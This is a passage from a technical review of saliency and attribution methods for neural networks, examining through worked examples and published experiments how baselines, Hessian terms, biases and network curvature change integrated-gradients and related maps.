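Part of the difference between paths may come from numerical error. Spectral IG's code approximates the integral using the gradient at the start of each step. If the function is x² and pixel x jumps from 0 to 1 in one step, the pixel scores 0 instead of 1. Two paths can therefore disagree even when the function has no interactions. When Kim and colleagues switched the layers on abruptly instead of gradually, average DiffID fell from 0.405 to 0.312, which they attribute to unstable integration. Guided IG has a similar weakness because it moves a tenth of the pixels at a time, and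 each pixel gets only about 20 of the 200 steps.

Completeness is a partial check on the integration. If the scores on a path do not add up to the change in output, the integration is inaccurate. But errors for different pixels can cancel in the total, so it is also worth doubling the number of steps to see whether the ranking stays the same.

Kim and colleagues also varied the output being explained, which was the softmax probability in their main experiments. Switching to the logit lowered Spectral IG's DiffID in all nine combinations of network and dataset, by 0.129 on average. Replacing Spectral IG with IG lowered it by 0.119 on average, so the choice of output mattered about as much as the choice of path.

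### How much the baseline matters

The most direct evidence on baselines comes from an appendix to the same paper. Kim and colleagues ran the three path methods on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18 and three baselines. The table shows the DiffID scores.

| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
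| Blurred copy of the input | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with a black baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. IG also overtakes Guided IG when the baseline is blurred. Most of IG's disadvantage in this test therefore depends on the black baseline, and a study that used only black baselines would overstate how much the path matters in general.

Using a blurred baseline b changes both the straight path to the input x and the difference x − b. The path now runs through realistic-looking images, and the difference is large only where blurring alters the picture, mainly at edges. Multiplying by this difference emphasises edges even if the network's gradients are the same everywhere.

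Cui and Fan's criticism of implied baselines matters most when researchers apply gradient × input to a network's internal features instead of its pixels. The implied baseline is then all-zero features, which a black image does not usually produce. Cui and Fan also point out that DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, still outputs boxes and class scores for a completely black image. A map with a black baseline therefore explains only how the network's outputs differ from its outputs for the black image.

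Cui and Fan measured how far each map's total is from the change in output it should explain. On 5,000 ImageNet images, they tested LayerCAM, which multiplies a network's internal features by their gradients but discards negative gradients, alongside a version that keeps them and a form of IG. At the earliest of the five layers tested in VGG, the error was 287.7 for LayerCAM, 9.3 for the version that keeps negative gradients, and 0.18 for IG. Discarding negative gradients added far more error than using a single gradient. The drop from 9.3 to 0.18 does not isolate the effect of averaging gradients, because the baseline also changes from zero features to those of a black image. Cui and Fan acknowledge that maps with different baselines are not strictly comparable, and they did not vary the baseline by itself.

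They recommend this error as the main test of a saliency method. It is a useful check on integration. On DETR, IG's error for class probabilities was 0.27 at one internal layer, even with 256 steps and 2,000 for the worst cases. But a small error doesn't show whether the scores went to the right features. Every path method is complete when the integration is exact, so IG, Guided IG and Spectral IG would all have zero error, even though their maps rank pixels differently.

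### Same gradients, different weights

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG) keeps IG's path and baseline and changes how the gradients become scores. At each step along the line, IG divides the change in output among the features in proportion to gradient times distance moved. ERIG gives feature i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the feature's gradient and τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the shares are spread. The distance xᵢ − bᵢ has disappeared from the formula, so ERIG also removes the multiplication by the input.

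This can reverse a ranking without any higher-order terms. For the linear function 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), IG gives scores of 3 and 5, while ERIG with the paper's default τ = 3 gives 7.48 and 0.52. ERIG also gives some credit to features that the network ignores, because exp(0) is 1.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* also tests a version that multiplies each share by the sign of the gradient. The table shows results for ResNet101, all computed along the same 200-step line from a black image. Overlap measures how well the highlighted area matches the object's outline. Insertion measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels are added in order of score.

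| Weighting | Overlap | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.078 | 0.395 |
| ERIG | 0.162 | 0.489 |
| ERIG with gradient signs | 0.251 | 0.311 |

The signed version is best at outlining the object and worst at finding the pixels that raise the network's confidence. Restoring the sign had the same two effects on ERIG in all six networks tested. With the sign restored, opposing gradients along the path cancel, as they do in SmoothGrad, and this apparently removes more of the background than of the object. Researchers who compare a signed map with an unsigned one could easily mistake this cancellation for an effect of Taylor terms.

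The paper also tests twelve baselines. For EVA-02, a vision transformer, replacing the black baseline with Gaussian noise reduced overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 but raised insertion from 0.591 to 0.612. For ResNet101, the same replacement barely changed overlap. Other single-colour baselines gave results close to those for black. ERIG, the method used in these tests, does not multiply by distance from the baseline, so the change in EVA-02's maps must come from the different gradients and output changes along the new line.

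### Functions with known coefficients

Changing the saliency method always risks changing several properties at once. An experiment can instead keep the method fixed and change the function it explains. This is easiest when we know the function's formula, because we can then calculate every Taylor term and delete any of them. We can train a network on the function, then retrain it with an interaction removed from the function. If the saliency map changes in the predicted way, the interaction is responsible.

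Butler and colleagues' function of eight features and Torop and colleagues' network trained on a known product are partial examples of this design. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests sensitivity and attribution methods, including IG, on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection with three known equations whose only two nonlinear terms are each a product of two variables. According to the paper, an average state used as a baseline may never occur in the system, and the line from it to the input may cross states with no physical meaning.

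An experimenter who trains a network on a known function has to check the network's derivatives as well as its predictions. The network can closely match the function's outputs at the training points and still have quite different derivatives between those points.

### Truncation at each order

For a trained network without a known formula, we can replace the function with its Taylor polynomial up to order one, two or three, and apply exactly the same method to each. With f = 3x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 2), the IG scores are:

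| Highest order kept | Expanded at the baseline | Expanded at the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0 | 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 3 | 4.33, 2.67 | 4.33, 2.67 |

When the expansion is taken at the baseline, x₁ ranks first from the start and the third-order term only adds to the scores, but when it is taken at the input, the second-order terms reverse the ranking. An experiment that stopped at order two would also miss all of x₂'s credit with either expansion point. Researchers running a truncation test therefore have to state the expansion point and add orders until the ranking stops changing.

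The calculation need not involve every third derivative. Let gᵢ(α) be the gradient for feature i at fraction α of the line, and dᵢ the feature's distance from the baseline. For the expansion at the baseline, the IG score up to order three is

dᵢ [gᵢ(0) + ½gᵢ′(0) + ⅙gᵢ″(0)]

Comparing integrated gradients (IG) truncated at orders one, two and three requires only the gradient and its first two derivatives along the line from baseline to input, which automatic differentiation can compute for all features at once. For the logit of a ReLU network, both derivatives are zero at almost every baseline, so all three truncations give the same map, even if full IG gives a different one. The comparison is therefore informative only for smooth networks or smoothed versions of ReLU networks. Singla and colleagues compared maps with and without second-order terms but did not include third-order terms.

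### Changing only the curvature

The most demanding design changes the higher-order terms inside the network and leaves the first-order terms alone. The example function shows that this is possible in principle. Add the term 2(x₁ − 1)²x₂², which is zero at both the baseline and the input and has a zero gradient at both points:

| | Original function | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Output at baseline and input | 0 and 7 | 0 and 7 |
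| Gradient at baseline | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Gradient at input | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |
| IG | 4.33, 2.67 | 3, 4 |

IG now ranks x₂ first. The method, the endpoints, and the outputs and gradients at both endpoints are the same as before, so only the higher-order terms could have caused the reversal. Adding 2x₁²(x₁ − 1)² instead would leave the IG scores unchanged, because this term involves only one feature and has no net effect between the endpoints. Interactions can therefore shift IG attribution between features even when the endpoint outputs stay the same, while curvature within a single feature matters only if it changes that feature's total effect.

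Researchers have changed the curvature of real networks by smoothing their activations or retraining them, but both approaches can also change the first derivatives. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to compare networks whose outputs and gradients closely match at the inputs under study, and report how well they match. If the gradient maps stay nearly the same while the IG or SmoothGrad maps change, curvature is the likely cause. If all the maps change, the first-order terms may be responsible.

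## Experiments that add second-order terms to a map

The most direct way to test whether higher-order terms affect a saliency map is to compute the map from first derivatives, add the Hessian and see what changes. Singla and colleagues did this for ImageNet classifiers in 2019 and found that the Hessian made little difference when the network was confident. In 2020, Deng and colleagues reported that second-order terms clearly improved maps of handwritten digits.

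### A first-order and a second-order map

Singla and colleagues score features by looking for the small change to an image that would raise the loss most. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the input, H its Hessian and Δ the change to the image. Their first-order map, called CAFO (context-aware first-order), is the Δ that maximises

g·Δ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖²

The second-order map, CASO, is the Δ that maximises

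g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖²

Here ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of their squares. The saliency map shows the absolute change to each feature. The λ₂ penalty keeps the change small, and the λ₁ penalty sets the changes to the least important features to exactly zero.

To isolate the Hessian, Singla and colleagues set λ₁ to 0. Both problems then have exact solutions, where I is the identity matrix:

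CAFO: Δ = g / (2λ₂)

CASO: Δ = (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹ g

CAFO is therefore a rescaled gradient map of the loss, while CASO stretches the gradient in directions where the loss curves upwards. The CASO objective has a maximum only if the penalty outweighs the curvature, which requires λ₂ > L/2, where L is the largest eigenvalue of H. Singla and colleagues used λ₂ = L/2 + 10 for both maps. CASO then stretches the most curved direction by a factor of 1 + L/20 relative to a direction with no curvature. If L is 2, for example, the Hessian can change the relative scaling of directions by at most 10 per cent.

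### Where the curvature comes from

The logits of a ReLU network have a zero Hessian at almost every input, but the loss does not. Singla and colleagues derived its Hessian exactly:

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Each column of W is the gradient of one class's logit, p is the list of softmax probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal.

H is the covariance matrix of the logit gradient of a class drawn at random with the probabilities in p. A feature's diagonal entry in H is large when the feature affects the logits of the likely classes very differently. The gradient of the loss is the average of the same logit gradients, weighted by p, minus the correct class's logit gradient.

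The Hessian for a single photograph has billions of entries, but the formula makes it manageable. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, a 2018 paper, had already proved that the rank of H is at most the number of classes. Singla and colleagues used this structure to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors from a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which took 4.2 seconds per image on one graphics card.

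All the curvature in CASO comes from the softmax and the logarithm in the loss, which limits what the experiment can show. If we explained a logit instead, the Hessian would be zero and the two maps would be identical. *TASTE* (2026) uses the logits' zero Hessian to compute the curvature of softmax probabilities from first derivatives of the logits. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) describes attempts to get around the zero Hessian, including one that trains a second network to predict the first one's gradients.

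### When the two maps should agree

Singla and colleagues' main theorem concerns networks with many classes and predictions with probability close to one. In that limit, they argue, the Hessian has only one sizeable eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. The second-order term then multiplies every component of the gradient by the same factor, so adding it doesn't change how the map looks.

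The argument starts with the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. Suppose there are c classes, the predicted class has probability p₁, and the other classes share the rest equally, with probability ε each. The matrix then has one eigenvalue of c·p₁·ε, another c − 2 eigenvalues of ε, and one of zero. The eigenvector for the largest is proportional to the list of prediction errors, which W converts into the gradient. The largest eigenvalue exceeds each of the other nonzero ones by a factor of c·p₁:

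| Classes | Probability of predicted class | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |

With two classes, there are no other nonzero eigenvalues. If w₁ and w₂ are the logit gradients and class 1 is correct, then

g = −p₂(w₁ − w₂)

H = p₁p₂(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ

Singla and colleagues left the case of few classes open. With two classes, CAFO and CASO depend on the same difference, so they are exactly parallel at any confidence, and the Hessian can never change the map.

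The factor of 900 is too high for most real images, because classifiers rarely spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. For a photograph of a dog, a network might assign 90 per cent to the right breed, 5 per cent to each of two similar breeds and almost nothing to the other 997 classes. The factor is then about 2.7, as with three classes.

The proof also has a gap. Singla and colleagues drop the smaller eigenvalues because each is tiny compared with the largest. But with 1,000 classes there are 998 smaller eigenvalues, and their sum, 998ε, exceeds the largest eigenvalue, 900ε. Whether we can ignore them depends on W, because the small contributions of the less likely classes add up if many of those classes have logit gradients in similar directions.

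For example, take a classifier with 1,001 classes and two features, u and v. The logit of the correct class is constant. Of the other classes, 600 have the logit u + 4v and 400 have u − 4v, plus constants that make all 1,000 equally likely. Because v's coefficient is positive in some of these logits and negative in others, most of v's effect cancels in the gradient. It does not cancel in the Hessian, whose leading eigenvector points almost exactly along v. The table shows the resulting scores of v relative to u.

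| Probability of correct class | L | λ₂ | CAFO: v relative to u | CASO: v relative to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.85 | L/2 + 10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.32 | L/2 + 10 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.98 | 0.32 | L/2 + 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

At a probability of 0.50, the Hessian reverses the ranking and puts v first. At 0.98, the maps nearly agree because the Hessian is too small to matter next to a fixed penalty. The theorem does not explain this agreement, since the Hessian still points along v and not along the gradient. The covariance of the logit gradients shrinks towards zero as the probability of one class approaches 1, so the factor 1 + L/20 also approaches 1. If we reduce the penalty to match, as in the last row, the Hessian reverses the ranking again.

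Singla and colleagues checked their approximation in a simulation with random logit gradients and evenly spread errors. With the predicted probability fixed at 0.9999, the approximation improved quickly as they increased the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. But independent random gradients have no systematic shared directions, so the simulation doesn't cover the case where the proof fails.

### The test on ImageNet

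For the main experiment, Singla and colleagues computed both maps for 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50. They scaled each pair of maps to the same length and plotted the size of the difference against the network's confidence. The maps were nearly the same for confident predictions and differed substantially for unconfident ones. In their sample images, the differences for low-confidence predictions are visible.

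Both maps use the same network, image, output and penalties, so the Hessian must cause the differences at low confidence, apart from any due to optimisation errors. The comparison therefore shows that second-order terms of the loss can noticeably change a map even in a ReLU network. But the size of the difference does not show how often the ranking changed, because a map can also differ from the gradient map by exaggerating its strongest pixels without reordering them.

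The agreement at high confidence is harder to interpret because it could come from the alignment in the theorem or from a small Hessian and a fixed penalty, as in the example with 1,001 classes. Singla and colleagues report that the constant they added to L/2 hardly affected the maps once it was above a threshold, as we would expect if the penalty dominated. Measuring the angle between g and Hg would distinguish between the two explanations, because that angle does not depend on the penalty.

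The optimisation may also have made the maps more alike. According to the paper's appendix, the algorithm started from a blank map and took ten steps. The first step is always a multiple of the gradient, and the Hessian affects the map only from the second step on. Stopping before the solution converges could therefore leave CASO's map closer to CAFO's than it should be.

Singla and colleagues repeated the test on the same images with SE-ResNet-50, which contains sigmoid functions and so has curved logits. They saw a similar trend. For such a network, the Hessian of the loss has an extra part:

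Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ∇²zₖ is the Hessian of the logit for class k. This part also shrinks when a correct prediction becomes more confident, because the prediction errors pₖ − yₖ approach zero. The result therefore suggests that the pattern is not limited to ReLU networks, but it does not show that curvature in the logits is unimportant. A map of the logits themselves would not have these shrinking weights.

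Singla and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that the second-order map is more faithful to the network when confidence is low. The experiment shows that the two maps differ at low confidence, but not which is more faithful.

### The sparsity penalty

The visible improvement in the paper came from the other penalty, λ₁. For each image, Singla and colleagues raised λ₁ until the map went blank, then picked the map with the highest loss among those with at least 75 per cent of their pixels at zero. They compared the results by eye with the gradient map, SmoothGrad and IG, and theirs showed much less speckle around the object.

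They describe this penalty as a way to take account of dependencies between features. For the first-order map, though, the exact solution treats each feature separately:

Δᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(0, |gᵢ| − λ₁) / (2λ₂)

The penalty subtracts λ₁ from the size of every derivative and sets the score to zero if the result is negative. With derivatives of 5, 3 and 1 and a λ₁ of 2, the scores are in the proportion 3 to 1 to 0. The map is cleaner, but the remaining features keep their order, and the penalty adds no information about interactions. Someone comparing a sparse CASO map with a plain gradient map could easily credit the Hessian with an improvement that comes from this subtraction.

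### Repeats on other networks

*H-Sets* (2026) compares CAFO and CASO on a larger scale, but only as baselines for its own method. It tests four networks on ImageNet and CUB, a set of bird photographs, with 1,000 correctly classified images. The ROAD score measures how far the classifier's output falls as the highest-ranked pixels are replaced with noisy estimates from their surroundings. A higher score means the map highlighted pixels the network relied on.

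| Network | ImageNet: CAFO | ImageNet: CASO | CUB: CAFO | CUB: CASO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ResNet101 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Adding the Hessian did not change the score, to two decimal places, in any of the eight comparisons. The test was sensitive enough to separate other methods. IG, for instance, scored 0.06 for MobileNetV3 on ImageNet and 0.56 on CUB. The CAFO and CASO maps were not identical, since a measure of how concentrated the scores are differed slightly in most cases, but the differences had no measurable effect on which pixels mattered to the network.

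A supplementary test in *H-Sets* replaces random groups of pixels and correlates the change in the logit with the scores of those pixels. CASO showed no clear advantage over CAFO here either. Correlations for both methods were close to zero in most cases, and the differences between them were well within the variation between runs. CASO was also much slower, taking 2.44 seconds per ImageNet image with VGG16, compared with 0.04 for CAFO.

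This supports Singla and colleagues' practical conclusion on four other networks, but it leaves out the cases where they found that the Hessian matters. Correctly classified images tend to have confident predictions, and the paper does not report separate scores for images with uncertain predictions.

### Second-order terms on handwritten digits

Deng and colleagues used much smaller networks and the MNIST digits. They first tested how closely second-order terms can reproduce existing methods. For IG, they computed one map from the usual integral and another from a second-order Taylor expansion at the input. They measured the error as the squared length of the difference between the maps divided by the squared length of the integral map, averaged over 3,000 validation images. The table also gives the expansion's average error in predicting the change in output between the image and the baseline.

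| Network | Error in the output change | Error in the IG map |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order polynomial | 0% | 0.12% |
| Three-layer sigmoid perceptron | 8.4% | 3.50% |
| Three-layer sigmoid convolutional network | 42.0% | 40.29% |

The error for the polynomial should be zero, and Deng and colleagues attribute the small error they found to numerical integration. The 40.29 per cent error for the convolutional network is a ratio of squared lengths, so the difference is about 63 per cent as long as the IG map itself. The error in the IG map tended to be larger for images where the expansion predicted the output badly, with a correlation of 0.72.

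The first two orders are therefore enough for the perceptron but not for the convolutional network, where much of the IG map depends on something beyond second order. We cannot tell how much the second-order terms contributed, because the paper does not give the error of the first-order reconstruction, gradient × input, relative to IG. We also cannot tell from the length of the difference whether the same pixels ranked highest.

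The second test compared first- and second-order maps. It removed a square from the image and compared the sum of the missing pixels' scores with the actual change in output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. Adding second-order terms lowered infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 for the sigmoid convolutional network and from 0.84 to 0.75 for one with softplus activations.

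Deng and colleagues conclude that higher-order terms help to improve the explanation. These terms improve the prediction of output changes, especially for the sigmoid network, but infidelity can fall without any change in what a map highlights. For example, if f = 2u² + v², the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero, the first-order terms at the input give u and v scores of 4 and 2, but removing each feature by itself lowers the output by only 2 and 1. Adding the second-order terms corrects the scores to 2 and 1. The infidelity for removing single features falls from 2.5 to 0, but u still scores twice as high as v.

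### Output, distance and measure

The two studies are compatible because they differ in three ways that affect how much the Hessian can matter. Singla and colleagues explained the loss, while Deng and colleagues explained the network's output. The loss's curvature in ResNet-50 comes only from the softmax and logarithm and shrinks as confidence rises, whereas Deng and colleagues used networks with sigmoid and softplus activations, which are themselves curved. Singla and colleagues also removed differences in scale before comparing maps, while Deng and colleagues measured infidelity, which penalises scores that are too large or too small overall.

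Distance from the expansion point may matter most in determining how much second-order terms change a map. A first-order term grows in proportion to that distance, and a second-order term grows with its square. For a function with a slope of 1 and a second derivative of 0.1, the second-order term is 0.5 per cent of the first-order term at a distance of 0.1, but 50 per cent at a distance of 10. Deng and colleagues expanded all the way from a digit to a blank image, while Singla and colleagues used a penalty that limited the change to the image to at most one twentieth of the gradient's length.

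A larger distance does not always make the second-order term more useful, because the terms after it grow even faster. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested this in language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They scored internal components, mostly attention heads, instead of input words. A component's exact score is the change in the log-probability of the correct next word when the component's activity is replaced with its activity on another text. Attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates this score as g·δ, where δ is the change in activity. They added ½δᵀHδ to this estimate and kept everything else the same.

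They tested 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows four of the combinations. In the names task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

| Model and task | First order | Second order | Second order, five steps | IG, ten steps |
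|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |

The second-order term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was Pythia-410M on the names task, where it more than doubled the error because δ was too large for the expansion. Splitting δ into five shorter steps, with a new gradient and Hessian at each, solved the problem. IG did about as well with ten gradients, so averaging gradients along the path can capture the same curvature without computing the Hessian.

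Unlike the image studies, this one has exact scores against which to judge the ranking. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task but came 27th in the first-order ranking. Adding the second-order term moved it to 12th. On a task about comparing numbers, the five-step version raised the overlap between GPT-2's estimated and true top five heads from 70.1 to 83.2 per cent. Across all heads, however, Zhang and Wang found that the second-order term improved the rank correlation only slightly or not at all. Most of the benefit was near the cut-off for selecting heads.

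These results concern internal components, and each correction includes only the curvature within one component, not interactions between components. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) applies the Hessian to a language model's input words, but only as one part of a larger method.

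## Experiments that change the network

An experiment can keep the saliency method and change the network it explains, rather than add terms to the map. If curvature makes two methods disagree, they should agree more closely on a network with less curvature. Researchers have changed the network in two ways, by removing the biases (the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums) and by smoothing or training the network so that its gradient changes more slowly.

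### Networks without biases

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) wanted to produce IG maps with a single gradient computation. They proved that the logits of a ReLU network without biases satisfy F(ax) = aF(x) for any positive a, so IG with a zero baseline equals gradient × input exactly. The proof also covers leaky ReLU, average pooling and max-pooling, but not the softmax, so the explained output has to be a logit.

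A ReLU network without biases is still nonlinear. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) has a kink where x₁ equals x₂. At (2, 1) it outputs 1, while x₁ alone would give 2 and x₂ alone would give 0, so the pair has a Harsanyi dividend of −1. IG and gradient × input still give the same scores, 2 and −1, because the line from zero to the input never crosses the kink.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. Their ResNet-50 had no normalisation layers, which usually add constants of their own. To measure the gap between gradient × input and IG, they took the difference between a pixel's two scores, divided it by the size of the IG score, and averaged the result over pixels and images. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

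| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Gap, with biases | Gap, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 points and nearly closed the gap. The small gaps that remain come from approximating IG's integral with a finite number of steps.

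Higher-order Taylor terms cannot explain why the gap is large with biases and absent without them, because the logits have no such terms at almost any input in either version. Curvature in the broader sense does explain it, because the biases put kinks on the line from the baseline to the input. This is strong evidence that such kinks cause the usual gap.

The size of the gap is weaker evidence about which pixels rank highest. If every gradient × input score were twice the IG score, the gap would be 100 per cent and the rankings would be identical. Pixels with IG scores near zero can also inflate the average gap. Hesse and colleagues show example maps from the ordinary AlexNet in which the two methods highlight visibly different areas, but they did not compare rankings across the dataset.

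The agreement also depends on the zero baseline. If we explain max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 1), the line from baseline to input crosses the kink halfway. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the distance from the baseline gives x₁ a score of 2, while IG gives it 1. A bias-free network can therefore show the usual gap again with a nonzero baseline.

### How much of IG's advantage comes from multiplication

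Bias-free networks also help separate the effects of IG's two steps, averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input and multiplying by the input. In these networks, the averaging changes nothing, so any difference between IG and the plain gradient map must come from the multiplication.

Hesse and colleagues compared the methods on AlexNet by replacing pixels, in order of their scores, with those from a blurred copy of the image. In two tests, they measured the correct class's logit while keeping only pixels with positive scores or only pixels with negative scores. In the other two, they measured accuracy while keeping or removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores.

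| Measure | With biases: gradient | With biases: IG | Without biases: gradient | Without biases: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, positive pixels kept (higher is better) | 3.62 | 7.57 | 3.87 | 7.38 |
| Logit, negative pixels kept (lower is better) | 3.88 | 1.67 | 4.34 | 2.21 |
| Accuracy, top pixels kept (higher is better) | 20.78 | 25.22 | 19.75 | 21.79 |
| Accuracy, top pixels removed (lower is better) | 11.82 | 11.12 | 11.25 | 11.68 |

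On the first measure, IG leads the gradient by 3.95 in the ordinary network and by 3.51 in the bias-free one. Its lead on the second measure is also nearly the same in both. Multiplying by the input is enough to produce a lead of this size, even without kinks along the line. The two accuracy measures differ more between the networks. Without biases, IG's lead when the top pixels are kept falls by more than half, and its small lead when they are removed becomes a small deficit.

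These are two separately trained networks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hesse and colleagues did not include a score for gradient × input on the ordinary AlexNet, which would have shown directly how much the averaging adds there. On the bias-free AlexNet, the single-gradient version matched IG to within 0.04 on all four measures.

### A steadier map or a different map

Experiments that lower the curvature mostly measure stability, meaning how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. A network can gain stability without highlighting different features at the original input, and the reverse is also possible. Three functions of u and v illustrate this:

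| Function | Gradient map at (0, 0) | Gradient map at (0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2u + v | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 2u + v + 5v² | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |
| u + 2v | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The second function adds 5v² to the first. This doesn't change the map at (0, 0), but a small change in v now reverses the ranking of the features. The third function is as stable as the first but ranks the features in the opposite order. A stability score would therefore distinguish the second function from the other two, but not the first from the third.

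Stability is still relevant to higher-order terms, because SmoothGrad must match the gradient map if the gradient is constant around the input.

### Smoothing the activations

Work on curvature and saliency maps grew rapidly after Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, that barely visible changes to a photograph can turn its saliency map into one the attacker chooses. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the saliency map of a picture of a cat. On VGG-16, the attack worked against six methods, including the gradient map, gradient × input and IG, without changing the predicted class of any image.

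They argued that the network's curvature makes its maps easy to manipulate. For softplus networks, they proved a limit on how far the gradient's direction can turn between two nearby inputs with the same output. The limit is proportional to softplus's sharpness β, so a smoother network has steadier maps. To fix this, they kept the trained weights, replaced each ReLU with softplus at a β of about 1, and computed the map from this smoothed network. As they lowered β, the maps of the manipulated images moved back towards the originals.

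More noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two kinds of smoothing are equivalent for a single neuron max(0, w·x) if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. But every gradient of such a neuron is a multiple of w, so neither kind of smoothing can change the ranking of features. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the maps look similar.

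They also compared the smoothed network's gradient map with the ReLU network's map of the same image, which directly tests whether smoothing changes the map. The two maps were similar at high β and became less similar as β fell. At low β, the gradient maps began to resemble those of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network by fixed rules. For DenseNet-121, the attack had to start from a β of 30 because at smaller values the smoothed map no longer resembled the original. Smoothing therefore changes the map as well as making it more stable, although these comparisons measured overall similarity, not feature rankings.

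But smoothing also changes the first derivatives. For the earlier function 0.8u + max(0, v − 1) at (2, 2), the gradient map scores u at 0.8 and v at 1. With softplus at β = 10, v still scores 1.00. At β = 1, v drops to 0.73, so u ranks first, and the output rises from 2.6 to 2.9. The ranking changed because the first derivative with respect to v changed, so we cannot attribute the reversal to higher-order terms alone.

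In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues moved the smoothing into training. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with softplus, weight decay (which keeps the weights small) and a penalty on the size of the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its size from products with random vectors. They then added noise of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range to the test images and correlated each new map with the original:

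| Map | Ordinary network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| IG | 0.53 | 0.82 |

All three maps became much steadier. Each correlation compares two maps from the same network, so the correlations don't show whether the smoothed network's maps highlight different pixels from the ordinary network's.

### Training for low curvature

The size of the Hessian is an awkward measure of curvature because it depends on scale. Doubling a function doubles its Hessian without making it any less linear. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide by the size of the gradient:

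C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here f is the loss, ‖H‖ is the largest factor by which the Hessian can stretch a vector, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Penalising C directly would be slow, so Srinivas and colleagues penalise an upper limit on it that can be computed without data. The limit is a sum over layers, with each layer's curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers up to that point. Weighted sums have no curvature, but steep ones magnify the curvature of the activations that follow, so they control both curvature and slope. To control curvature, they use a softplus activation shifted to pass through zero and penalise its learned sharpness, β. To control slope, they fix the maximum slope of the convolutional layers at one and penalise the slope of the normalisation layers.

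The table shows averages over test images for ResNet-18 on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The standard network uses softplus with a β of 1,000 to approximate ReLU.

| Training | Gradient size | Hessian size | Curvature C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 270.9 | 77.4% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70.4 | 77.4% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 77.3% |
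| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 77.2% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 77.3% |

The combined method cut curvature more than tenfold with almost no loss of accuracy, and three- to fivefold in three further combinations of network and dataset. A separate test on CIFAR100 showed that not every component was necessary. The new activation alone reduced C to 57.5, and the limit on normalisation layers alone reduced it to 65.8. With the limit on convolutional layers alone, C was 358.9, higher than in the standard network.

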